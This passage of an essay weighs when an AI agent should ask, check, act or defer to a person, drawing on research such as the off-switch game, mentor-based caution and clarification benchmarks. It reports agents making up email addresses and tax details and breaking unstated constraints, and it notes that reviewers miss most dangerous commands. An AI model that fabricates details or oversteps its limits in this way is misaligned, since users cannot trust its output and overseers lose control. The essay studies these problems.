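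However, the losses in this simulation are small, and an agent that picks a bad option can switch a step later. The essay also includes an example with a larger harm. A familiar option yields 1 per step, and an unfamiliar one either yields 2 per step or causes a single harm of 50, after which the agent can return to the familiar option. With 10 steps left, the unfamiliar option is worth trying only if its chance of being good is above 0.84. With 500 steps left, a chance above 0.09 is enough, because the agent has time to make up for the harm. Anthony DiGiovanni, whose work the essay criticises, replied that we don't know how long the horizon is and that he had never argued for defaulting to inaction.

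The result changes if the agent can't recover from the harm. Suppose a bad outcome ends the run and yields no further reward. Over T steps, trying the unfamiliar option is worth 2pT, where p is the chance of a good outcome, and staying with the familiar one is worth T. The unfamiliar option is therefore better only if p is above 0.5, however long the horizon is, because a longer horizon increases the possible gain and the possible loss equally.

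Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) describe an even starker case, "Heaven or Hell", in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*. One action leads to high reward forever and another to low reward forever, and the agent can't tell which is which without trying one, so no learning method can guarantee a good result. They point out that much of learning theory avoids this problem by assuming that an agent can recover from any error or start again. Some of it measures an agent's performance only from its current position, so an agent already in Hell counts as a success.

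The objection therefore holds for steps that can be undone, and a designer should let a system try some of those to learn from them. The system has to get its information about irreversible steps in some other way. The database agent could read connection logs, practise on a copy that nobody uses, or learn from someone who already knows what is safe.

### Learning from a mentor

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) combines a version of maximin with a mentor, which is a person or a known-safe program that can choose an action on the agent's behalf. The agent has many models of how the world might work and updates the probability of each as it learns. It takes the most probable models until they cover a fixed share of its belief, such as 95%, and picks the plan that does best under the worst of them. A larger share makes the agent more pessimistic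 because it also considers less likely models.

To decide whether to ask, the agent randomly draws one model of the world and one model of the mentor, according to their probabilities, and uses them to estimate how well the mentor would do. If the estimate exceeds the agent's worst case by more than a random margin, the mentor chooses the step. The mentor also chooses if every plan has a worst case of zero.

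Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and that the probability of asking falls towards zero. They also prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never be the first to cause something that has not happened before. For each such event, the agent has a model that matches the real world until the event happens and then predicts zero reward forever. Until the event happens, no observation can count against this model, so a sufficiently pessimistic agent keeps considering it and avoids causing the event, even if the designers never described or thought of the event.

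This protection requires extreme pessimism. If β is the share of belief that the agent covers and w is the initial probability of the model in which the event is ruinous, the chance of failure is at most (1 − β) / w. If w is one in a million, a β of 0.95 guarantees nothing. To guarantee a chance of failure below 1%, the agent has to leave less than a hundred-millionth of its belief uncovered. Cohen and Hutter suggest that letting the mentor act first for a while would make the requirement easier to meet.

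The agent also avoids new events that would be harmless or useful. For example, if nobody had ever deleted a staging database, the developer might have to delete the first one. The calculations are intractable except with very simple models, and the proofs show what happens eventually but not how soon. The design is more useful for understanding what caution would require than for building a system.

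In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) study how often an agent has to ask a mentor for help. In each round, the agent sees a situation and either acts or asks. They define a catastrophe as any irreparable harm and calculate the overall chance of avoiding one by multiplying the chances of avoiding it in each round.

They assume that an action the mentor would take in one situation is almost as safe in a similar one, with the added risk at most proportional to the difference between the situations. The agent never observes the risk itself, so it can learn only from the mentor's answers. They define "regret" as the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe minus the agent's.

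The paper's first theorem shows that if the number of questions grows more slowly than the number of rounds, the worst-case regret approaches 1, so the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe even though the mentor never would. The proof divides the possible situations into so many small regions that the agent never asks about most of them, so it has to guess in those regions. Each wrong guess adds only a little risk, but over enough rounds a catastrophe becomes nearly certain.

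The second theorem gives a positive result when the mentor's policy belongs to a class that the agent knows and that standard methods could learn if mistakes did little harm. The agent mostly follows what it has learned, occasionally asks at random, and always asks when the situation is too far from any in which the mentor chose the action the agent is considering. Both its regret and the share of rounds in which it asks then fall towards zero. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, cite this work as proof that agents must keep asking at a constant rate or risk catastrophe, which leaves out the second theorem.

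But the share of rounds in which the agent asks a question can fall extremely slowly. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the bound on that share shrinks like T^(−1/(4n+2)), where T is the number of rounds and n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. Halving the bound takes 64 times as many rounds with one dimension and about 4.4 trillion times as many with ten. An agent may do better than the bound, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that it will become independent within any practical time.

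The agent is also only as safe as its mentor. Plaut and colleagues suggest that it may be better not to use the system if there is no mentor that is almost always safe. The mentor must also be available whenever the agent asks, which the drone can't count on.

A useful agent must do more than avoid catastrophe, since an agent that did nothing might avoid it too. The 2025 paper by Plaut and colleagues therefore adds rewards. Under similar assumptions, it proves that an agent can come close to the mentor's average reward while asking less and less often, even when some errors are irreversible and the agent cannot start over. The agent can learn to avoid such errors from the mentor's answers instead of by making them.

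All of these designs need an agent that asks in unfamiliar situations, and language models don't do this reliably. Gulati and colleagues gave three models office tasks with missing information and a tool for asking the user, and ran 100 sessions with each model. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23%, and Gemini 3 Flash in none. Newer models have since replaced all three. Some of the gaps were harmless, so not asking wasn't always a mistake. But the models worked on the same seven basic tasks, so the wide difference in how often they asked came mostly from the models themselves.

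## When it is unclear what the person wants

An agent can know a lot about the world and still not know what its user meant. Suppose the developer's account has two databases, staging-1 and staging-2, that fit the description "the old staging database". Based on their names and the developer's earlier messages, the agent estimates a probability of 0.70 that the developer means staging-1 and 0.30 that they mean staging-2.

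### A procedure for ambiguous requests

An agent can handle such a request in four steps:

1. List the plausible readings of the request.
2. Work out the next action under each reading. If they all lead to the same action, take it.
3. If they lead to different actions, work out whether the user or the world holds the missing information.
4. Compare the expected values of asking, checking and going ahead, and choose the best.

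Many ambiguities disappear at step 2. "Old" could mean the database created first or the one nobody uses any more, but this makes no difference if a single database is both. Sometimes the readings call for different actions only later. An operator who tells the inspection drone to look at the far pier again may want closer pictures or a second set from the same distance. The drone has to fly to the pier either way, so it can set off at once and ask on the way.

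Step 3 prevents the agent from asking the wrong source. *Clarify the User or Verify the World?* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a customer who wants a later flight. Only the customer knows how much later, while the airline's system holds the ticket number and the list of available flights. An agent that only asks questions asks the customer for the ticket number, and an agent that only looks things up books the wrong flight. Li and colleagues classified 19,022 steps from τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, and found that 89.1% concerned information about the world and 10.9% information from the user. The shares will differ in other kinds of work, but an agent that asks the user about every doubt will ask many questions it could have answered itself.

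### Two candidates for deletion

The payoffs are the same as before: 10 for deleting the right database, −190 for deleting the wrong one, and a deduction of 2 for asking a question. If p is the probability that the developer means staging-1, the expected payoff of deleting it without asking is again 200p − 190, which is −50 at p = 0.70.

Suppose the agent asks which of the two databases the developer means, and the developer names the right one. The agent deletes it and gains 10, so asking is worth 10 − 2 = 8. This value doesn't depend on p, because the agent deletes the right database under either reading. A yes-or-no question about staging-1 would be worth only 0.70 × 10 − 2 = 5 if the agent did nothing after a "no".

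Acting without asking is better than asking only when 200p − 190 > 8, which means p > 0.99. Declining is worth 0, so it is never the best option while the developer can answer and meant one of the two databases. If there is a probability q that the developer meant neither, asking is worth 10(1 − q) − 2, and declining is better than asking once q exceeds 0.80.

The agent could also read the connection logs, which takes time worth 0.5. Say the logs point to the database the developer meant 90% of the time, whichever it is. The probability that they point to staging-1 is

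0.70 × 0.90 + 0.30 × 0.10 = 0.63 + 0.03 = 0.66,

and the probability of staging-1 then rises to 0.63 / 0.66, or about 0.95. In the other 34% of cases they point to staging-2, whose probability rises to 0.27 / 0.34, or about 0.79.

If the developer can answer, the agent should ask without reading the logs first. Neither result from the logs would raise its confidence above the 0.99 it needs to act without asking, so it would have to ask anyway, and reading them reduces the payoff from 8 to 7.5. The logs would have to be right more than about 98.5% of the time to be worth reading.

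If the developer can't be reached, the action threshold is 0.95 and the agent would decline without the logs, for a value of 0. When the logs point to staging-1, its probability is 0.955, just above the threshold, so the agent deletes it. When they point to staging-2, the agent declines. The expected value is

0.63 × 10 − 0.03 × 190 = 6.3 − 5.7 = 0.6,

slightly more than the 0.5 that the check costs. The margin is very thin, and logs that were right 89% of the time would be useless. They are also only indirect evidence, since they record who used a database and not which one the developer had in mind.

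### Separating the two kinds of doubt

To follow this procedure, an agent has to distinguish doubt about the request from doubt about the world. Matsnev does this with a prompt alone. At each step, the model reports its confidence in its chosen action and, separately, a score from 0 to 1 for how much the request leaves out. If that score reaches a set threshold, the agent asks, even if it is confident in the action. The scores and the model's explanations stay in its history for later use.

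Matsnev tested this with five models on shopping and household tasks, half of them deliberately underspecified. He used the F1 score, which is high only if the agent asks in most of the underspecified tasks and in few of the others. On the household tasks, the average F1 was 73% higher than with a single confidence score and 36% higher than with a single score that stayed in the history. The method needs no extra calls to the model, but it relies on the model's own report, and models tend to be overconfident. It also covers only the choice between asking and going ahead, not whether to check something first.

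Li and colleagues use repeated sampling instead. Their system, PROUR, has a model propose several readings of the user's goal independently, and then estimates how likely each possible next action is under each reading. It measures the spread of these probabilities by their entropy, H, which is 0 when one action is certain and grows as the probability spreads over more actions. If pₖ is the set of action probabilities under reading k, and p̄ is the average over all readings, then

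doubt about the world = the average of H(pₖ)

doubt about the user = H(p̄) − the average of H(pₖ).

Suppose four of five readings mean deleting staging-1, one means deleting staging-2, and the action is certain under each. The average of H(pₖ) is then 0 and H(p̄) is about 0.50 using natural logarithms, so all the doubt is about what the user meant. Now suppose all five readings mean staging-1, but under each one the model gives equal probability to deleting it now and backing it up first. H(p̄) and the average of H(pₖ) are then both about 0.69, so all the doubt is about the world.

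PROUR asks the user a question when its uncertainty about them is above 0.25. Otherwise, it makes a read-only check if its uncertainty about the world is above 0.20, and acts if it is not. It deals with the user first because what it needs to look up may depend on what they meant. A separate small model writes the questions. Li and colleagues trained it by rewarding questions whose answers raised the model's estimated probability of the user's true goal or the correct next action.

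On τ-bench's retail and airline tasks, an agent succeeded 28.17% of the time on average with PROUR and 17.40% without it, and PROUR reduced the number of steps from about 29 to 21. A version that could only ask averaged 25.15%, and one that could only check averaged 22.85%. The check-only version did slightly better than PROUR on the airline tasks (30.0% against 29.33%), but on the retail tasks it scored 15.7%, below the 16.8% of the agent without PROUR. Prompting a model to choose between asking, checking and acting gave 25.75%, so much of the improvement doesn't depend on the entropy calculation. With a stronger model as the agent, PROUR raised success from 37.12% to 48.20%.

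PROUR's thresholds ignore how harmful a mistake would be. Li and colleagues chose them to match labels on 240 example steps, so the same amount of doubt triggers a question before a harmless step and before a deletion. Five samples can also miss an unlikely reading. If there is a 0.05 probability that the developer means staging-2, and the samples reflect this, all five will point to staging-1 about 77% of the time. The agent would then detect no ambiguity and delete staging-1, although the probability that the developer meant it is only 0.95 and the agent should ask whenever that probability is below 0.99.

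*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem with fixed thresholds by having the agent estimate the value of the information each question would provide, instead of asking until its uncertainty is low enough. On household planning tasks, this method satisfied users' preferences 13–15% better than a model trained to ask questions, and it asked a fifth as many. In the same study, ordinary reasoning models asked for fewer clarifications when given more reasoning effort, so a designer can't expect extra thinking to fix a tendency to guess.

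### What agents do with incomplete requests

Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, made 285 underspecified tasks by removing one or two details from complete ones, then ran agents on them. In 121 tasks the agents always failed without the missing detail, in 94 the results varied, and in 70 the agents reliably filled the gap themselves. Asking a question in those 70 would have been unnecessary, even though the requests were also incomplete.

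Pu and colleagues counted a task as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeded. On 100 tasks that involve outside tools, Claude Opus 4.5 solved all the complete versions and 47% of the underspecified ones, or 78% of the underspecified ones when it could question a simulated user. GPT-5.2 asked questions in 97% of its runs, compared with 73% for Opus 4.5, and the share of underspecified tasks it solved rose from 42% to 74%. On underspecified software repairs, GPT-5.2 asked in 81% of runs and its share rose from 69% to 91%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 11% and its share stayed at 79%.

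Being able to ask therefore helps a good deal, but it usually doesn't make up for all the missing information. Counting the best of three attempts also favors agents that guess, since an agent that deleted the wrong database twice and the right one once would pass.

These tasks are missing details, whereas the developer's request could mean two different things. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested both problems in *AM-Bench*. They took 48 tasks and made the goal, the context (data sources and other inputs) or the constraints (rules about what the agent may do or access) either ambiguous or missing. They ran five models in four harnesses, the programs that pass information to a model and carry out its tool calls, for a total of 20,160 runs.

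Nobody answered the agents' questions in these runs. To estimate how the agents would have performed with answers, Huang and colleagues replaced the result of each run in which an agent asked a question with that agent's average result on the complete version of the task.

| Information given | Finished the task | Kept to the constraints | Did both | Did both, with answers (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
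| Complete | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | – |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% | 31.6% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 36.6% |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% | 34.4% |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 29.1% |
| Constraints ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% | 36.8% |
| Constraints missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 3.2% |

Agents failed to finish most often when goals were missing, but missing constraints did the most damage overall. Without the constraints, agents finished as many tasks as they did with complete instructions, but they broke a rule in every task they finished. This is partly a result of the design, since an agent can't be expected to follow a rule that nobody has told it. But some of the rules protected things like stored credentials, where a careful agent might have asked before going further.

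Huang and colleagues report that agents rarely ask when constraints are unclear. The estimated gain from answers is 3.2 percentage points, which would mean that agents asked a question in roughly one run in 20, if the runs in which they asked were otherwise typical. An agent that doesn't know its goal gets stuck and has a reason to ask, but it can finish a task without knowing a constraint. A user with time to specify only one thing should therefore specify what the agent must not do or touch.

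The estimates also suggest that agents notice a missing goal more readily than an ambiguous one. Without answers, agents did worse when the goal was missing than when it was ambiguous. Answers would have reversed that order, because there was far more to recover in the missing-goal runs where agents asked questions. Pu and colleagues similarly observed that vague phrases such as "the file" often led agents to confident but wrong assumptions, whereas deleting the phrase could make the gap easier to see. "The old staging database" is one such phrase because it reads like a full description.

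Agents may also make up details they haven't been given. Thirty of the desktop tasks by Shayegani and colleagues are ambiguous or lack details, and agents made up email addresses and amounts of money to transfer. One agent filling in a tax form assumed that the user was a citizen and had a disability, because this lowered the tax. GPT-5 set out to act on an unsupported assumption or take a similar shortcut in 26 of the 30 tasks, and fully carried it out in 15. On average, the nine models set out to do so in 74.0% of the tasks and carried it out in 42.6%.

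Shayegani and colleagues call this blind goal-directedness, meaning that an agent pursues the goal it was given whether or not doing so is feasible, safe or sensible in the context. Prompts telling the agent to consider these things, or to reflect before acting, reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. Shayegani and colleagues refined the tasks in pilot runs until they reliably produced the behaviour, so the rates do not estimate how often agents guess in ordinary use. The models also date from 2025 or earlier, and newer versions exist. The invented details are still a particular concern because the finished form or email looks complete, and the user cannot tell from it which parts the agent made up.

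### Asking early or late

A clarification helps less once the agent has done work that depends on the answer. Gulati and colleagues measured this on 84 underspecified tasks, most of them run with three models. They supplied the missing information after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the expected number of steps, and compared these runs with ones where the agent had it from the start or never received it.

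On short tasks with outside tools, agents that never learned the missing goal had a success rate of 0.40, again counting the best of three attempts. Learning it after 10% of the steps raised the rate to 0.78, close to the 0.80 of agents that knew it from the start. After 30% the rate was 0.50, and after 70% it was 0.39, no better than never learning it. Information about missing inputs, such as which data source to use, became less useful more slowly. The success rate was 0.46 when agents learned it after 10% of the steps, 0.36 after 50%, and 0.33 when they never learned it.

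Gulati and colleagues conclude that clarification past the middle of a task leaves an agent worse off than never asking, but their results on software repairs contradict this. Agents that learned the goal after 90% of the steps succeeded at a rate of 0.71, compared with 0.46 for those that never learned it, and late information of the other three types helped too. This is probably because an agent can rewrite code when it learns what the user wanted, while a short series of tool calls leaves less room to start again. The steep fall for missing goals is also based on only 18 combinations of task and model.

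A fixed rule such as "ask in the first 10% of the task" would therefore be a mistake. The database agent may not discover the two candidates until it has listed everything in the account, and asking then is just as useful because the agent has not deleted anything. A better rule is to ask before the first step that depends on the answer and is hard to reverse. When left to decide for themselves, the models that asked questions asked rather late for this purpose. GPT-5.2's first question came on average 43% of the way through a session, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's at 50%.

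### Which questions help

A question is useful if the answer would help with the task and the user can give it. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) studied both conditions by removing information from software bug reports. They found that details of the error, such as the error message, were more closely associated with a successful repair than a description of what the software should have done. The ranking is uncertain because the confidence intervals overlap.

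Users were more often able to answer questions about things they could see or do. A user can look up the answer to "Which Python version?" but has to solve part of the problem to answer "What is the optimal version?" Similarly, it is better to ask for the record of function calls that a program prints when it fails than to ask in what order its internal components run.

Vijayvargiya and colleagues then trained a small model, CLARITI, to ask questions that met both conditions. CLARITI questioned a simulated user before a separate agent attempted the repair.

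| Who asked the questions | Average number of questions | Faults repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 22.4% |
| GPT-5 nano | 5.2 | 29.6% |
| GPT-5 | 5.1 | 35.6% |
| CLARITI | 3.0 | 36.8% |
| Nobody, but the agent had the full report | 0 | 41.6% |

CLARITI did about as well as GPT-5 with 41% fewer questions. When Vijayvargiya and colleagues left out the reward for answerable questions, the repair rate fell to 24.4%. They conclude that unanswerable questions do harm by filling the agent's context with useless material. However, 24.4% is slightly higher than the 22.4% without any questions, so the result shows that such questions are mostly wasted, but not that they are worse than asking none. The simulated user also knew exactly what was in the original report, while a real user may know more or less.

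How often an agent asks questions is a poor measure of how well it judges when to ask. *CLEAT* (2026), which trains agents to ask for clarification, compares several methods on a mix of vague and complete instructions. It finds that methods that ask about vague instructions at similar rates can differ substantially in how well they distinguish vague instructions from complete ones. A designer should therefore also count the questions an agent asks when the instructions are complete.

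The wording of a question also matters. Pu and colleagues found that the most common problem with agents' questions was poor quality, chiefly because agents packed several questions into one. The database agent could ask, "Do you mean staging-1, last used in March, or staging-2, last used yesterday?" The developer can answer in a word, and the dates may remind them of something they had forgotten. If the agent asked, "Could you give more details about the database?", the developer would have to guess which details it needed.

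### Too many questions, and stated assumptions

Asking too many questions can make users trust the agent less, and the returns diminish. Pu and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 different descriptions of its user and counted its questions over 300 runs. When they described a busy executive whom the agent should interrupt only to prevent a factual failure, it asked 124 questions, and the answers raised the share of the work it got right by 16.7 percentage points. With no description, it asked 186 questions and gained 23.3 points. When they described a supervisor ready to answer, it asked 266 and gained 25.6 points. Going from 124 to 186 questions therefore added 6.6 points for 62 more questions, while the next 80 added 2.3.

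An agent can often avoid a question by going ahead on the likeliest reading and stating its assumption. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that when users could cheaply correct the agent afterwards, their method worked out that asking was not always efficient. The database example shows why. Suppose the hosting company keeps deleted databases for a week, and that restoring the wrong one and deleting the right one lowers the payoff by 5. Deleting staging-1 and telling the developer is then worth

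10 − 0.30 × 5 = 8.5,

compared with 8 for asking first. Acting is better here because the expected cost of a correction, 1.5, is less than the 2 for a question.

But this assumes that the developer reads the message and notices every mistake within the week. A wrong deletion that they miss still has a value of −190, so if they miss a share m of the mistakes, acting is worth 8.5 − 58.5m, which falls below 8 once m reaches just under 1%. Few people read an agent's messages that carefully, so even with a week to undo the deletion, the agent should normally ask.

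Stated assumptions work better for drafts and other results that the user will look at anyway. If someone asks for a quarterly report without saying whether they mean calendar or financial quarters, the agent can choose one and say so at the top. A reader who wanted the other will see this before using the figures, and is less likely to miss the mistake there than in a log of completed actions. If the report takes 30 steps to build, though, asking first may take less work than rebuilding it. An agent can't give itself permission this way, for example by stating that it assumes it may delete a database.

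## When to leave the decision to a person

The database agent could defer to a person instead of asking which database the developer means. It would describe the deletion it proposes and let the person approve or stop it. How much this helps depends on what the person knows and how carefully they decide.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes this choice as a game between a human and a robot. Its original purpose was to study whether a machine would let people turn it off. The robot is considering an action that has a value of U to the human. It aims to get the best result for the human, but it is unsure what U is. The robot moves first and has three choices:

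- It can act at once without consulting the human, for a value of U.
- It can switch itself off, for a value of 0.
- It can tell the human what it proposes and wait. The human then lets it go ahead, for a value of U, or switches it off, for a value of 0.

A rational human who knows U will allow the action if U is positive and stop it if U is negative. Waiting therefore yields the larger of U and 0, and its expected value is E[max(U, 0)], where E is the average over everything the robot thinks U might be. Since max(U, 0) is never less than U or 0, waiting is on average at least as good as acting or stopping. It is strictly better whenever the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative.

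In the database example, U is 10 if the candidate is right and −190 if it is wrong. At p = 0.95, acting and stopping are both worth 0, while deferring is worth 0.95 × 10 = 9.5. A perfect answer was worth the same at this probability, because the agent learns from the person's decision whether the deletion is a good idea. At p = 0.99, acting is worth 8 and deferring 9.9. However, the game subtracts nothing for the person's time. If a request subtracts 2, as a question did earlier, deferring at 0.99 is worth only 7.9 and the agent should go ahead.

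The result also requires the robot to be uncertain. A robot that is sure U is positive has no incentive to wait, even if it is mistaken, so an overconfident robot is hard to correct. Making the robot more uncertain than the evidence warrants is a poor remedy. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues calculated that this strengthened the robot's incentive to wait but reduced the value it produced, and that the loss was steeper when the robot had more actions to choose from.

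### When the person makes mistakes

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of an autonomous car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. It would be irresponsible to show the toddler a big red off switch, because the car has a clear task and the toddler can't judge how well it is driving.

Most reviewers fall somewhere between a toddler and a perfectly rational human. Suppose the developer makes the wrong decision with probability e, whether the deletion is right or wrong. Deferring is then worth

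p(1 − e) × 10 − (1 − p)e × 190.

At p = 0.99 this is 9.9 − 11.8e, which is more than the 8 from acting only if e is below 1.9 / 11.8, or about 0.16. The tolerable error rate depends heavily on the agent's confidence.

| Probability that the candidate is right | Value of acting | Value of stopping | Value of deferring if the person never errs | Deferring is best if e is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
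| 0.50 | −90 | 0 | 5 | 0.05 |
| 0.90 | −10 | 0 | 9 | 0.32 |
| 0.95 | 0 | 0 | 9.5 | 0.50 |
| 0.99 | 8 | 0 | 9.9 | 0.16 |
| 0.999 | 9.8 | 0 | 9.99 | 0.02 |

When the agent has a 0.95 probability of being right, asking the developer is worthwhile if the developer is right more than half the time. At 0.999, most of the deletions blocked by a reviewer who errs 5% of the time would be good ones. At 0.50, asking the same reviewer is no better than stopping, because half the candidates are wrong and each mistaken approval loses 190. An agent with a doubtful candidate and a careless reviewer should therefore drop the deletion.

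These figures apply only to deletions the agent has permission to make. If the agent needs the developer's approval to delete something, it can't skip that approval just because the developer is error-prone.

People's mistakes aren't equally likely in both directions, either. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model a person who errs less as the stakes rise, and who approves an action with probability

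1 / (1 + exp(−U / β)),

where a larger β means a less reliable person. With β = 10, this person approves the right deletion about 73% of the time and almost never approves the wrong one. At p = 0.99, deferring is then worth about 7.2, less than acting, but only because of needless refusals.

They also derive a general formula for a robot whose belief about U follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². The advantage of deferring over the better of acting and stopping is

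σ²S − |μ|C,

where S is the average rate at which the person's chance of approving rises with U, and C is the probability that the person overrules the robot's best guess. A more uncertain robot has more reason to defer, but only if S is positive. If the person's approvals have nothing to do with how good the action is, S is 0 and deferring can't help, however uncertain the robot is.

### When each side knows something the other doesn't

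The developer may know about a migration planned for next week but not have read the connection logs, while the agent has read the logs and knows nothing about the migration. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) extends the game to such cases, where both sides want the same result but each sees only part of the situation.

In one example, a person wants an agent to delete some files by running code. The person knows whether the computer's operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0. The agent knows whether the code is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

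| Operating system | Value of running legacy code | Value of running modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Version 2.0 | −1 (the code fails harmlessly) | +5 |

Suppose the agent always asks for approval but can't say which code it has. On version 1.0, running the code is worth (3 − 5) / 2 = −1 on average, so the person refuses. On version 2.0, it is worth (−1 + 5) / 2 = 2 on average, so the person approves. The versions are equally likely and refusing is worth 0, so always asking is worth (0 + 2) / 2 = 1 on average.

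The pair can do better if the agent runs legacy code at once and asks only about modern code. The person still refuses on version 1.0 and approves on version 2.0, and the expected value is

(3 − 1 + 0 + 5) / 4 = 1.75.

Garber and colleagues show that no other pair of strategies does as well. A machine that has exactly the same goals as a perfectly rational person, and can consult that person, should therefore act without asking half the time.

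If the agent can tell the person which code it has, the person can approve legacy code on version 1.0 and modern code on version 2.0, and refuse the other two combinations. The expected value rises to (3 + 5) / 4 = 2, and the agent can defer every time. In general, Garber and colleagues prove that if the agent can tell the person everything it has observed, always deferring is among the best strategies. If the person can tell the agent everything they have observed, the agent can make every decision itself without lowering the expected value.

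More communication never lowers the best result the agent and the person can achieve together, since they can always ignore the extra messages. But if they still can't tell each other everything, it can make the agent defer less often. Garber and colleagues construct games about whether to run a piece of code in which letting the agent send one more message changes its best strategy from always deferring to almost never deferring. With the extra message, the pair can run the code in a combination of situations they couldn't single out before, but this may require the agent to act without deferring in some of them.

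Giving the person more information can have the same effect. In a variant with versions 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, if the person sees only the first digit, the best result is worth 1, and the agent reaches it by always asking. If the person sees the full version number, the best result rises to 4/3, but the agent can reach it only by running one of the two types of code without asking.

A request for approval should therefore include what the agent has observed that the person hasn't. For the database agent, that means the date of the last connection and the services that still use the database, as well as its name. But a designer can't assume that better requests will make an agent defer more often. If an action must always have a person's approval, the designer should make that a rule and not rely on incentives to make the agent ask.

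The person may also reject the strategy that is best in a model. In the file example, that strategy is to run code without consulting anyone, even though the code fails in a quarter of cases. This may be acceptable if the failure is harmless, but not if it is an unapproved deletion. Garber and colleagues point out that the payoffs may not capture everything the person cares about.

Their model also assumes that asking carries no penalty, that there is only one decision, and that the person is rational. Real replies can arrive late, and an operator may be unreachable. Garber and colleagues relax one of these assumptions by considering a person who infers nothing from being asked. For such a person, extra information can lower the payoff. They leave open how often their more surprising examples occur in practice.

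### Learning how much autonomy to take

The error rate e and the agent's ability in each situation are hard to know in advance. *Learning to Optimize Autonomy in Competence-Aware Systems* (Basich, Svegliato et al., 2020) proposes a system that learns from people's responses how much it can do alone. For each action in each situation, the system chooses one of four levels of autonomy.

| Level | What the person does | What the system can learn from |
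|---|---|---|
| No autonomy | Carries out the action | No signal |
| Verified | Approves the action before it starts | Approval or disapproval |
| Supervised | Watches and can take over | An override, or none |
| Unsupervised | Nothing | No signal |

The system estimates how likely each response is and picks the permitted level of autonomy with the lowest expected loss, which includes the person's effort. More autonomy doesn't always reduce that loss, because a supervised robot that people keep overriding may take more of their time than one that asks first. The system must get a person's agreement before trying a level outside its current limits, a safeguard that Basich and colleagues call gated exploration.

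In a simulated test of the method, a campus delivery robot had to cross roads and go through doors without knowing which doors it could open. At first it asked for approval for 45.8% of its actions. After 150 trips on the same route, it no longer asked for approval. It left 12.5% of its actions to a person and carried out the rest unsupervised. Learning the best level of autonomy for nearly every situation on that route took about 275 responses, or about 375 when the start and destination varied.

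The right form of human involvement can change within a single manoeuvre. In another simulation, a car had to pass an obstacle by driving into the oncoming lane. It needed approval before pulling out. Once it was in the oncoming lane, it could no longer stop safely to wait for an answer, so a person had to supervise and take over if necessary.

Basich and colleagues define competence as a property of the person and the machine together. If the person doesn't understand what the robot can do and keeps refusing to let it act, the robot will learn to rely on them even for actions it could perform well. The proof that the system eventually finds the best level of autonomy assumes that the person responds consistently and settles into a stable pattern.

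### Deferring where the person adds most

It seems natural to send a person the cases in which the machine is least certain, but they may not know any better. Lin and colleagues describe a method called learning to defer, which takes the person's ability into account. The system should defer when

its own expected loss > the person's expected loss + the cost of asking.

Suppose somebody has to choose today which of several failing servers to restart, so declining isn't an option. A mistake counts as a loss of 100 and a request to a person as a loss of 2. For one group of servers, the agent has a 30% chance of choosing wrongly, and so does the person, because the documentation is missing. The agent's expected loss is 30 if it chooses and 32 if it defers. For another group, the agent has a 5% chance of choosing wrongly, but the person set those servers up and has only a 1% chance. The expected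 loss is 5 if the agent chooses and 3 if it defers. The agent should therefore make the first choice itself and defer the second, even though it is much more certain about the second.

A designer can't get this result by adjusting a confidence threshold, because confidence in the machine's answer doesn't measure how reliable the person's answer would be. The designer needs records of how people decided similar cases and how those decisions turned out to train such a system. Lin and colleagues also report that common confidence-based training methods can miss the best combination of predictor and deferral rule, even with unlimited data.

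The value of deferring also changes during a task. Suppose the agent retires a database by deleting its backups and then the database itself. If it has the wrong database, deleting the backups causes 60 of the 190 units of harm. At p = 0.95, a perfect reviewer improves the expected result by 0.05 × 190 = 9.5 before the first deletion, by 0.05 × 130 = 6.5 between the two, and by nothing after the second.

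Lin and colleagues also argue, in general terms, that deferring to a person can recover the most before the agent commits itself, and may recover less as side effects accumulate. Waiting to defer can also be useful, because the agent may learn that it doesn't need help, but it risks taking an irreversible step in the meantime.

### How well people review requests

These calculations depend on how often reviewers catch bad actions, and the available figures for software agents are low. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,053 paid testers using the company's coding agent. During each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers stopped 143 of these commands (13.6%). They stopped about 17% of those shown early in a session and about 5% of those shown after 50 or more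 requests.

These results come from a company explaining why it was replacing manual approval with an automated check. The testers also worked in an environment set up for the study, with none of their own code at risk, so they may have been less careful than a developer with a live database. But they knew they were being evaluated, though not on what, which might have made them more careful.

If the database agent's reviewer were like these testers, deferring could be worse than declining. Suppose the developer approves every right deletion and stops 13.6% of the wrong ones. At p = 0.90, deferring is worth

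0.90 × 10 − 0.10 × 0.864 × 190 = 9 − 16.4 = −7.4,

compared with 0 for declining and 9 for deferring to a perfect reviewer. At 0.95, where a reviewer can help most, deferring is worth 1.3, which is less than the 2 it costs to interrupt the developer. Asking this developer for approval isn't worthwhile at any probability. If a rule requires approval, the agent still has to ask, but the request offers little protection.

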